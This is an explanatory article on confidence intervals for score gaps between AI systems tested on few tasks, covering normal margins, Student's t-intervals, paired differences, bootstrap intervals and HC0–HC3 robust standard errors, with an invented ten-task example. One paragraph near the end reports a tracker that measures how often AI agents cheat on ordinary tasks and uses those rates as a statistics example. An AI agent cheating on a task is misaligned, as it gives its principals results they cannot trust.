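# Confidence intervals for score gaps between AI systems tested on few tasks: normal margins, robust standard errors and Welch t-intervals

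## What an interval for a score gap is supposed to tell the reader

A confidence interval for the score gap between two AI systems is a range around the measured gap, which is system A's mean score minus system B's. Researchers report it to show how much the measured gap may differ from the true gap because of chance. The scores come from an evaluation, or benchmark, which is a list of tasks, such as bugs to repair in a codebase, with a rule for grading each one. A run is one attempt by one system at one task, and a system may make several runs at the same task.

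Chance can affect a score gap in two ways. The evaluators chose some tasks and left out others that would have served as well, so one system may have been lucky in the choice of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) raises this possibility in its opening lines. Language models also tend to give different answers when given the same task twice, so a second run can produce a different score.

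Both kinds of luck matter more when an evaluation has few tasks, as many current ones do. Expert-written tasks are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 annotated legal contracts with an estimated price of about $2 million. It also lists a mathematics benchmark of 15 competition problems and a machine-learning benchmark of 75 contests. Benchmarks for agents, systems that act through software tools over many steps, are often as small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine of them from one public leaderboard, and five had between 33 and 65 tasks.

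### Ten tasks and two systems

The invented dataset below is small enough to check by hand. Systems A and B each run once on each of the same ten tasks, and each run gets a score from 0 to 100. The last row gives the paired difference, A's score minus B's on the same task.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 45 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 55 | 10 | 95 | 65 | 40 | 58 |
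| System B | 47 | 57 | 82 | 7 | 72 | 17 | 27 | 67 | 57 | 17 | 45 |
| Difference | 33 | -12 | 8 | 23 | -2 | 38 | -17 | 28 | 8 | 23 | 13 |

The score gap is 13 points in A's favour. A did better on seven tasks and worse on three, and the per-task differences range from -17 to 38 points.

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers scatter around their mean. It is the square root of the variance. System A's variance is the sum of its scores' squared distances from their mean, 58, divided by nine, one less than the number of tasks. This gives a variance of 740 and a standard deviation of 27.2. System B has a variance of 690 and a standard deviation of 26.3. The ten paired differences have a variance of 361 and a standard deviation of 19.0.

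A standard error is a different thing, though the two often trade places in published charts. It is the estimated standard deviation of an *estimate*, such as a mean, over repetitions of the whole study. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains it with the blood sugar of 36 people, whose mean was 106 and whose standard deviation was 30. Another 36 people from the same town would give a somewhat different mean. Habibzadeh simulated 10,000 such samples, and the 10,000 means had a standard deviation of 5.01. Nobody needs to repeat a study that often, because a formula gives nearly the same answer from one sample:

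$$\text{standard error of a mean} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent observations, and $30/\sqrt{36} = 5$. The formula gives $27.2/\sqrt{10} \approx 8.6$ points for system A's mean and 8.3 points for system B's.

The formula uses the standard deviation of the sample itself. A sample of 36 people gives a fair estimate of the spread in the town, but a sample of ten tasks gives a much rougher estimate, which causes most of the difficulty with small evaluations.

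### What the 95% refers to

Most confidence intervals for a mean or a difference of means are the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The analyst chooses the multiple based on how often the interval should contain the true value. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it does, and a nominal 95% interval is meant to have 95% coverage.

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is a property of the procedure that produces them. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace this idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who insisted that coverage applies to a long series of intervals and never to a single one. Once a study has produced an interval, say from 2 to 9, the true value either lies in it or does not. Saying that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 2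 and 9 also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each value was before the data came in.

Few readers interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one of these, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all of them false according to the survey's designers. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, so the 2% figure may be too low, but surveys with different questions also found widespread misreadings.

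Greenland and colleagues put the chance that a 95% interval contains the next study's estimate at 83% when the two studies are independent, equally precise and otherwise ideal. The chance is below 95% because the second estimate has an error of its own. Anyone who plans to rerun an evaluation may be tempted to assume it is 95%.

Coverage is still the right standard for an interval because researchers can check it. They simulate many datasets for which they know the true value, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain that value. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations this way, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. If a method's nominal 95% intervals contain the true value in only 88% of such trials, they miss it 12% of the time instead of 5%. The intervals are too narrow, and someone who relies on them will report nonexistent differences more than twice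 as often as they expect.

However, the count depends on how the simulation generates its data. Every interval rests on assumptions about how the data arose, and Greenland and colleagues stress that the coverage holds only where those assumptions do. A method that reaches its stated coverage in a simulation with bell-shaped scores can still fall short of it on real scores.

### Paired and independent samples

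Two samples are independent when nothing links an observation in one to an observation in the other. Examples are the separate patient groups in a drug trial, or the results two AI companies report on different random selections from the same question bank. Samples are paired when each observation in one has a partner in the other, as when two AI systems attempt the same ten tasks.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses school exams to explain the gain from pairing. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence of a difference in ability.

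The arithmetic is short. When the samples are independent, the variances of the two means add up. When they are paired, part of the variation is common to both systems and cancels in the subtraction:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when both systems score high on the same tasks and low on the same tasks. Its standardised form is the correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is about 0.75 for systems A and B. An analyst who ignored the pairing would add the variances, 740 and 690, divide by ten and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 12.0 points for the score gap. The paired differences have a variance of 361, which gives a standard error of 6.0. The gap is 13 points either way, barely larger than the first standard error but more than twice the second.

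A correlation of 0.75 is slightly above the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic found for leading models on popular evaluations, so real comparisons will usually gain somewhat less than this one. The gain can still be large when tasks vary more than systems do. In *UserSWE* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents on the same 72 tasks, average scores had a standard deviation of 0.283 across tasks and 0.073 across agents. *UserSWE* also gave every agent the same script for the simulated user on a given task, so that no agent could benefit from a more patient user.

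Paired scores also shouldn't be compared by the common method of drawing an interval around each system's mean and checking whether the two overlap. Greenland and colleagues show that even for independent samples, two 95% intervals can overlap when a direct test finds a difference at the 5% threshold. The overlap check is even less reliable for paired samples, because the separate intervals ignore the correlation between the two systems' scores. An interval for the score gap has to be calculated from the standard error of the gap.

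### Tasks like these, or exactly these tasks

The "true value" can mean two things. The first is the average gap between A and B over a wider population of tasks like the ten in the table. The second is the average gap they would show if someone reran exactly these ten tasks many times.

A score gap can be certain on the questions tested and still be worthless as evidence about questions in general. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52, with no randomness in their answers. The second model is better on those 100 questions, and rerunning the test would give the same result. But a different draw of 100 questions could easily shift either count by five or so, which is more than the lead of two.

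The US National Institute of Standards and Technology named the two targets in its February 2026 announcement of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The agency tested 22 language models and found that, on a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

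A decomposition from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why. Miller, who treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen larger population, splits each score into a mean, which the system would reach over endless runs at that question, and a random part that changes from run to run. The paired differences split in the same way. Write $T$ for the variance across tasks of the systems' long-run differences, and $R$ for the variance that randomness between runs adds to a single difference. With $K$ runs per system at each of $n$ tasks, the score gap has these variances:

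$$\text{wider population: } \frac{T + R/K}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{exactly these tasks: } \frac{R/K}{n}$$

The table of ten tasks cannot separate $T$ from $R$, because it has one run per system and task. Suppose, for illustration, that repeated runs by either system at any one task would scatter with a standard deviation of 8 points. Then $R$ is 64 plus 64, or 128, which leaves 233 of the observed 361 for $T$. The standard error of the score gap, in points, would be:

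| Runs per system and task | Wider population | Exactly these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 | 0 |

More runs can make the estimate of the score gap on these ten tasks as precise as anyone wants. They improve the estimate for the wider set of tasks much less, because only adding tasks can bring its standard error below 4.8.

Some published intervals cover the wider population of tasks and others cover only repeated runs of the same tasks, so a reader has to check the method to find out which. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) bases every interval on 37 task averages, each taken over a system's five runs at that task, which suits the wider population. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested each configuration five times on the same 50 tasks and bases one of its intervals on the spread of the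 five overall success rates. That interval doesn't account for how the result might change with 50 other tasks.

Wang regards the narrower target as a mistake in most evaluations, and criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for intervals that reflect only variation between runs. Wang accepts the narrower target when the specific items are what matters, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public or a famous open problem. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) is more favourable to it, because evaluators often build their set in advance and treat it as the whole population of interest. An auditor who must report how a system did on a prescribed list has good reason to do this, but someone choosing between two systems for next year's work does not, because the tasks will be different.

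An interval for the wider target, the score gap on "tasks like these", is valid only if the tasks resemble a random draw from some larger population. Evaluators seldom draw tasks at random. They collect what they can find, write or afford. Readers therefore need a clear description of the tasks to know what the interval applies to.

Neither target covers a change in the software around the model. An AI system consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank their subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, judged across different scaffolds. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the estimates for models by at most about 0.10. A narrow interval for the gap between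 systems A and B may therefore give little information about the models inside them.

With a single run per task, the ten differences can support an interval only for the score gap across the wider population of tasks, so that is the true value the interval should contain. Statisticians already have corrections that work for similarly scarce data in randomised trials with a handful of patients in each group. Robust variance estimates let each observation have its own error variance and correct for small-sample bias. Welch's method lets the two groups differ in spread and widens the interval when the variance estimate is imprecise.

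These corrections were developed for separate groups, which may differ in size and spread. Systems A and B were tested on the same ten tasks, so the analysis can use the ten differences in their scores. One unusual task can dominate those differences, or several tasks may come from the same codebase and have correlated results. In the table-top science experiments, scores bunched so heavily at the ends of their range that the researchers avoided the standard paired test. It is not clear that a correction for unequal groups helps with these problems.

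## The normal margin and how it fails with few tasks

The corrections that trial statisticians use all modify the normal margin, which is the interval from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Both the name and the number 1.96 come from the normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve.

### Where the 1.96 comes from

Suppose an evaluator measures the score difference between two systems on each of $n$ independent tasks, and knows $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that difference over the whole population of tasks. The mean difference then varies from study to study with a standard deviation of exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

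To turn that number into an interval, the evaluator also needs to know how the measured gap is distributed. The central limit theorem states that the distribution of the mean of $n$ independent observations with finite variance approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows, whatever the distribution of the individual observations. A normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so an interval that extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ on each side of the measured gap contains the true gap in about 95% of studies.

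In practice nobody knows $\sigma$. The evaluator estimates it from the same $n$ differences and uses the sample standard deviation $s$ in its place:

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of the paired differences, which is the score gap.

This formula treats the mean as normally distributed and uses $s$ in place of $\sigma$. Both approximations improve as $n$ grows, but one can fail without the other. For example, if the individual differences are normal, their mean is exactly normal even with two tasks, so any loss of coverage must come from using $s$.

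### Miller's framework and the size of evaluation it assumes

The standard recommendation for language models comes from a November 2024 paper by Miller. At the time, developers usually printed the highest benchmark score in bold and seldom tested whether its lead could be due to chance. Miller treats the questions as random draws from a larger population, so the central limit theorem applies to their average score. On this basis, Miller recommends reporting scores with the normal margin, and applying that margin to the paired differences when two models answer the same questions.

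The paper uses an invented example to show how confidence intervals can affect a decision. It compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points in Python coding and 2.7 points in multilingual arithmetic, but the 95% intervals for both leads include zero. Galleon leads by 2.5 points in competition mathematics, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8, so its lead is the only one that chance can't easily explain.

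The mathematics benchmark in this example has 5,000 questions and the smallest of the three has 164. That is the sort of evaluation the method was meant for. Miller states that the central limit theorem applies to scores with finite variance and "a large number of questions", and Anthropic, in its summary of the paper, describes evaluations with hundreds or thousands of them. Miller also gives a formula for planning an evaluation:

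$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

$V$ is the variance of the paired differences and $\delta$ is the smallest true gap that the evaluator wants to detect in 80% of studies. If scores range from 0 to 1 and $V$ is 1/9, a plausible value, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

With so many questions, $s$ is very close to $\sigma$ and 1.96 is practically the right multiplier. Even with 164 questions, the correct multiplier is only 1.975. The formula becomes unreliable when evaluators use it on benchmarks with ten or thirty tasks, and they get no warning because it yields an interval for any number of tasks above one.

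### A noisy standard deviation

Even if the paired differences are exactly normal and the central limit theorem isn't needed, the sample standard deviation from ten tasks varies a lot from one study to the next. In 95% of studies, it falls between 0.55 and 1.45 times the true value. If the true standard deviation were 19 points, an evaluator could easily get an estimate of 11 or 27. With 100 tasks, the range narrows to 0.86 to 1.14 times the true value.

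Overestimates of $s$ in some studies don't make up for the coverage lost to underestimates in others. When $s$ is 30% too low, the normal margin contains the true gap only 83% of the time, 12 percentage points below the intended 95%. When $s$ is 30% too high, the margin contains the gap 99% of the time, a gain of only 4 points, because coverage can't exceed 100%.

William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", worked out the remedy in 1908. Gosset studied the error of the mean divided by its *estimated* standard error:

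$$t = \frac{\bar d - \text{true gap}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

For normal data, this ratio follows Student's t-distribution. It resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, because a study that underestimates the standard deviation by chance inflates the ratio. The degrees of freedom determine how heavy the tails are. A single sample has $n-1$ degrees of freedom because the deviations from the sample mean must add up to zero, so any $n-1$ of them determine the last one.

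The t-interval has the same centre and the same standard error as the normal margin. Only the multiplier changes.

| Tasks | True coverage of the normal margin | Correct multiplier | Extra width compared with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 2.776 | 42% |
| 10 | 92% | 2.262 | 15% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 2.093 | 7% |
| 30 | 94% | 2.045 | 4% |

A 95% normal margin misses the true gap in 12% of studies with five tasks but in only 6% with thirty. Few readers would care about the difference between 6% and the intended 5%. These miss rates follow from the t-distribution, without simulation.

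That partly justifies the old rule of thumb that 30 observations are enough, but only for the multiplier. If the differences are strongly skewed, the mean of 30 of them may be far from normal, and the t-distribution does not correct for that.

### The ten tasks again

The ten paired differences between systems A and B have a mean of 13 points and a standard error of 6.01. The two intervals are:

$$\text{normal margin: } 13 \pm 1.96 \times 6.01 = 1.2 \text{ to } 24.8$$

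$$\text{t-interval: } 13 \pm 2.262 \times 6.01 = -0.6 \text{ to } 26.6$$

The interval based on the normal margin excludes zero, so an analyst using it would report that A is significantly better at the 5% level, but the t-interval includes zero, so the ten tasks don't establish which system is better. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equal, is 0.03 with the normal method and 0.06 with the t method.

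The t-interval is better here because the normal interval is labelled 95% but has only 92% coverage. Switching to the t-interval changes the verdict because it includes zero, but the best estimate is still 13 points in A's favour, and nearly all of the interval lies above zero. Treating the t-interval as proof that the systems are equally good would be a bigger mistake than using 1.96.

Ten tasks are too few to reliably detect a true gap of 13 points. By Miller's planning formula, an evaluation with this much scatter would detect a true gap of 17 points in 80% of studies. The formula is slightly optimistic for small evaluations because it uses normal multipliers. With the t-distribution, the gap needed for the same detection rate is about 19 points.

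The interval is wider because the standard deviation is estimated from only ten numbers. An evaluator who had already tested the same two systems on several hundred similar tasks could reasonably use the standard deviation from those tasks with a multiplier of 1.96. Using a standard deviation from other pairs of systems is riskier, since two versions of one model may disagree on far fewer tasks than two models from different companies.

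### Error bars in published evaluations

Most benchmark papers don't report a margin at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 of them in which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo's companion post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), gives the number of papers as 445. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, similarly concludes from the literature that researchers have adopted the existing statistical tools unevenly.

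When AI companies draw error bars, readers often can't tell what the bars represent. Arawjo's post gives several examples. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, labelled its plus-or-minus figure only as a "range". The research institute Epoch AI identified its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, from the evaluator METR.

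The label matters because a bar of one standard error is about half as long as a 95% interval. With a large sample, the bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues that readers treat it as almost certain to do so. If the scores are normal, the figure falls to 66% with ten tasks and 63% with five.

Anthropic's label in Arawjo's examples reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the observed data and recording how much the result varies among them. The label gives no confidence level, so the bars could be standard errors or intervals. The words "within problems" suggest that the resampling kept the problems fixed and varied only the runs. If so, the bars show how much the result would vary if the same problems were rerun, and they would be too short for a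 claim about problems of that kind, whatever the multiplier.

### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to ask for better reporting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results.

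AI 800-3, a finished NIST report, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. It finds that the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests on three large benchmarks, these models gave narrower intervals than the simple average. However, they need more assumptions, and Arawjo points out that small evaluations often have too little data to fit them.

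*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the AI 800-2 draft. The guide is for outside evaluators, who often have little money. It explains that the number of test items affects statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and advises evaluators to balance items and repeated trials against their budget. Interpreting results and evaluating agents are outside its scope. An evaluator with ten tasks can learn from it that ten may be too few, but it doesn't explain how wide the interval should be.

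Arawjo reports that guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and from NIST also call for confidence intervals without recommending a method for small samples. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, selects a method based on simulations with 15 to 100 items. For paired differences on a continuous score, its default is a variant of the t-interval. Arawjo strongly advises against ordinary bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because they were too narrow in almost all the simulated conditions.

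With fewer than 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations. The t-distribution doesn't justify it either, because a t-interval has its full 95% coverage with two or more tasks if the differences are normal. The better reason for caution is that ten scores are too few to tell whether the differences are even roughly normal. But a t-interval with its normality assumption stated is still more useful than a 13-point lead with no interval, which looks more certain than it is.

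### Two recent comparisons with few tasks

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. The same separate coding agent carried out the experiments for every model. The benchmark has eight tasks, with six runs per model on each. Its main measure is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

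Jaffe and Sherburn computed this interval with a two-stage bootstrap, resampling tasks and then runs within each task. Because the tasks are resampled, the interval applies to the wider population of similar tasks, which is the right population for a claim about research skill in general. Variation between tasks also accounts for most of the interval's width, since a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another.

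Resampling doesn't remove the small-sample problem. A simple bootstrap of a mean treats the observed tasks as the entire population, so it in effect divides the sum of squares by $n$ rather than the $n-1$ used in the sample variance. For systems A and B, this lowers the standard error from 6.0 to 5.7. The usual bootstrap interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means, would be roughly 2 to 24, which is slightly narrower than the already too narrow normal margin. The second stage in *TasteVal* resamples runs, which adds back some width, but not much when differences between tasks dominate.

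A rough calculation shows how much using a t value instead of 1.96 would widen the interval for Opus 5.5. The model refused one of the eight tasks, and when Jaffe and Sherburn scored every model on the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25, with an interval from 1.16 to 4.29. The multiplier is a geometric mean, so its logarithm is an ordinary average over tasks, and the interval is nearly symmetrical on that scale. If the half-width on that scale equals 1.96 standard errors, replacing 1.96 with 2.447, the correct t value for seven normal observations, would stretch the interval to about 1.0 to 5.1.

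The lower end would then be at parity with the best human experts. The estimate would still be that Opus 5.5 is more than twice as efficient as the experts, but the finding that it "significantly" outperforms them depends on how the interval accounts for there being only seven tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's multiplier, because an unusual draw of tasks tends to shift all the models' multipliers together.

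Some of their other comparisons use even fewer tasks. In one, they withheld the scoring method from the models on four tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its normal value. The paired interval ran from 19% to 104%, so they did not call the drop significant. With four tasks the critical t value is 3.182, and the same rough calculation gives an interval from about 12% to 195%. That interval includes both a large drop and a near doubling, so four tasks with this much variation can establish little about the effect.

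In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The tracker's front page gives each agent's result as a single percentage, such as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can't calculate an interval for the gap between two agents from these averages, because they would need the differences on the 25 scenarios.

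With 25 scenarios the t multiplier is 2.064, only 5% above 1.96, so the choice between them would matter much less than the shape of the scores. An average of 0.8% could arise if an agent cheated in 20% of its runs at one scenario and never at the other 24. The standard error would then be 0.8 points and the t-interval would run from -0.9% to 2.5%, which includes impossible negative rates. The normal interval would also include them, though it would extend slightly less far below zero because its multiplier is smaller.

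## Robust variance estimates from HC0 to HC3

Replacing 1.96 with a t value widens an interval but doesn't change its standard error, which can also be too small. Statisticians often compare the two groups of a trial with regression software. The original formula for the software's "robust" standard errors, HC0, underestimates the variance on average when the groups are small. HC1, HC2 and HC3 correct for this in different ways.

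HC0 to HC3 all treat the observations as independent. To apply them to systems A and B, we assume for now that the twenty scores came from twenty different tasks, ten for each system.

### Two groups as a regression

A regression describes how an outcome depends on one or more explanatory variables. To compare two groups, one variable is enough. Let $D$ be 1 for each of system A's scores and 0 for each of system B's, and fit this line to all twenty:

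$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is a system's score, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between that score and the system's true mean. Least squares, the usual fitting method, minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line. Since $D$ has only two values, the best-fitting line passes through the mean score at each value. The fitted intercept is therefore B's mean, 45, and the slope is the difference between the means, 13. Any standard error for the slope is also a standard error for the score gap.

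The ordinary standard error for a slope assumes that all errors have the same variance, which can make it inaccurate when the groups differ in size. In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Ding shows that the ordinary formula comes close to dividing each group's variance by the *other* group's size. Ding's example is a job-training experiment with 185 trained participants and 260 others, in which earnings varied more in the smaller group. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of $633 for the effect of training, while a formula that kept the two variances separate gave $671.

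### What the sandwich variance computes

The slope is a weighted sum of the scores. Each of A's ten scores has a weight of 1/10, and each of B's has a weight of -1/10. If the scores are independent, the variance of the sum depends only on these weights, $w_i$, and on the error variance of each score, $\sigma_i^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

Nobody knows the error variances. The sandwich variance replaces each one with the square of that score's residual, which is the distance between the score and its fitted value. Here the fitted value is the mean of the system's own scores. A's squared residuals add up to 6,660 and B's to 6,210, so the simplest version, HC0, is:

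$$V_{HC0} = \frac{6660 + 6210}{10^2} = 128.7$$

Its square root gives a standard error of 11.34 points.

One squared residual is a very poor estimate of a variance. System A scored 3 points below its mean on task 6 and 48 points below it on task 7. The squared residuals are 9 and 2,304, though the two scores may well have the same error variance. The method works because the inaccuracies tend to cancel when many squared residuals are added. According to MacKinnon (2011), in *Thirty Years of Heteroskedasticity-Robust Inference*, econometricians believed for decades that they needed a good estimate of each term before they could estimate the average, until Halbert White proved otherwise in 1980.

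With more explanatory variables, the same calculation takes a matrix form:

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\left(\sum_i e_i^2\,x_i x_i^\top\right)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Here $e_i$ is the residual of observation $i$, $x_i$ is the list of its explanatory variables, with a 1 for the intercept, and $X$ is the matrix with these lists as rows. The name "sandwich" comes from the identical matrices on either side of the inner one. In a second textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Ding calls the outer matrices the bread and the inner one, $M$, the meat.

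HC stands for "heteroskedasticity-consistent". Heteroskedasticity means that the error variance differs between observations, and a consistent estimate approaches the right value as the sample grows. White proved consistency only in that large-sample limit, so the proof doesn't establish how accurate the estimate is with ten tasks.

### Leverage, and why residuals are too small

Residuals are smaller on average than the true errors because each observation pulls the fitted line towards itself. For example, System A scored 10 on task 7, which is 53.3 points below its mean of 63.3 on the other nine tasks. Including task 7 lowers the mean by a tenth of that gap, to 58, so the residual shrinks to 48 points.

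That fraction is the observation's leverage, $h_i$, which runs from 0 to 1. In matrix terms:

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

For a comparison of two means, an observation's leverage is one divided by the size of its group, so each of the twenty scores has a leverage of 1/10.

The same fraction determines how much the squared residuals fall short. In a group of $m$ scores, each residual equals the score's own error minus the average error of the group. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared residual is:

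$$\sigma^2 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = \sigma^2(1 - h_i)$$

With ten tasks per system, squared residuals average 90% of the true error variance, and with three tasks they average 67%. If a system attempts only one task, its mean equals its only score, so the residual is zero however large the error. HC0 then includes none of that system's uncertainty, which may be the largest part of the total.

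In regressions with many explanatory variables, a single unusual observation can have high leverage even in a large sample. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (2026) describes how the residual at such a point tends to be small, so that HC0 assigns a low error variance to an observation that may have a high one.

### The four versions

HC0 makes no correction, while HC1, HC2 and HC3 multiply each squared residual by a factor greater than one. In the table, $N$ is the total number of observations and $k$ is the number of coefficients, which is two for a comparison of two means. The last column gives the variance that a group of $m$ scores contributes, where $s^2$ is the group's sample variance.

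| Version | Factor for each squared residual | Contribution of one group |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | $1$ | $\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{s^2}{m}$ |
| HC1 | $\frac{N}{N-k}$ | $\frac{N}{N-2}\cdot\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{s^2}{m}$ |
| HC2 | $\frac{1}{1-h_i}$ | $\frac{s^2}{m}$ |
| HC3 | $\frac{1}{(1-h_i)^2}$ | $\frac{s^2}{m-1}$ |

The entries in the last column follow from the squared residuals of a group, which add up to $(m-1)s^2$. The squared weights divide that sum by $m^2$, so the HC0 entry is $\frac{m-1}{m} \cdot \frac{s^2}{m}$. HC2 divides by $1 - 1/m$, or $(m-1)/m$, which cancels the first fraction and leaves $s^2/m$. HC3 divides by $(m-1)/m$ once more, which gives $s^2/(m-1)$.

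For the score gap between two systems, with $N_A$ and $N_B$ tasks, HC2 is therefore:

$$V_{HC2} = \frac{s_A^2}{N_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{N_B}$$

This is the familiar variance of a difference between independent means, and its square root is the standard error in Welch's test. It is also unbiased. Imbens and Kolesár (2016), in *Robust Standard Errors in Small Samples*, point out that comparing two groups is a special case. With other explanatory variables, HC2 is guaranteed to be unbiased only if all errors have the same variance. Here each residual depends only on errors from its own group, so HC2 is unbiased even if the two groups differ in variance.

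HC1 uses the same factor for all observations, which is right only if they all have the same leverage, as they do in two groups of equal size. With $m$ tasks in each group, the HC1 factor $N/(N-2)$ is $2m/(2m-2) = m/(m-1)$, which is also the HC2 factor, so HC1 and HC2 give the same standard error. The ordinary formula, which assumes equal variances, gives that standard error too when the groups are equal in size. An evaluator who has the same number of tasks for each system therefore gets the same standard error from a regression with or without the "robust" option, unless that option uses HC0 or HC3.

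HC3 comes from the jackknife, which repeats the analysis with each observation left out in turn and measures how much the estimate changes. In *From Replications to Revelations* (2024), Kranz notes that the enlarged residual equals the error in predicting an observation from all the others. For system A's score on task 7, dividing the residual of 48 by 0.9 gives 53.3, the score's distance from the mean of the other nine tasks. HC3 is biased upward because the mean of the other tasks is itself an estimate, which makes these prediction errors larger on average than the true errors.

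The size of these biases depends on how the tasks are divided between the systems. The next table gives the average variance estimate as a percentage of the true variance, calculated from the formulas above for systems whose scores have equal variance.

| Tasks per system | HC0 | HC1 | HC2 | HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 111% |
| 15 and 15 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 107% |
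| 3 and 27 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 145% |

The rows with 15 and 15 tasks and with 3 and 27 tasks both total 30 tasks. HC1 fails in the uneven split because it multiplies every squared residual by 30/28, a 7% increase, while the squared residuals of the system with three tasks should be increased by 50%. An evaluator might get such a split by running an expensive new agent on three tasks and comparing it with an older agent's results on 27 others.

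### The ten-task dataset as two separate groups

If systems A and B had attempted different tasks, their sample variances of 740 and 690 would give these results.

| Version | Variance | Standard error | Gap with normal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC0 | 128.7 | 11.34 | -9.2 to 35.2 |
| HC1 and HC2 | 143.0 | 11.96 | -10.4 to 36.4 |
| HC3 | 158.9 | 12.61 | -11.7 to 37.7 |

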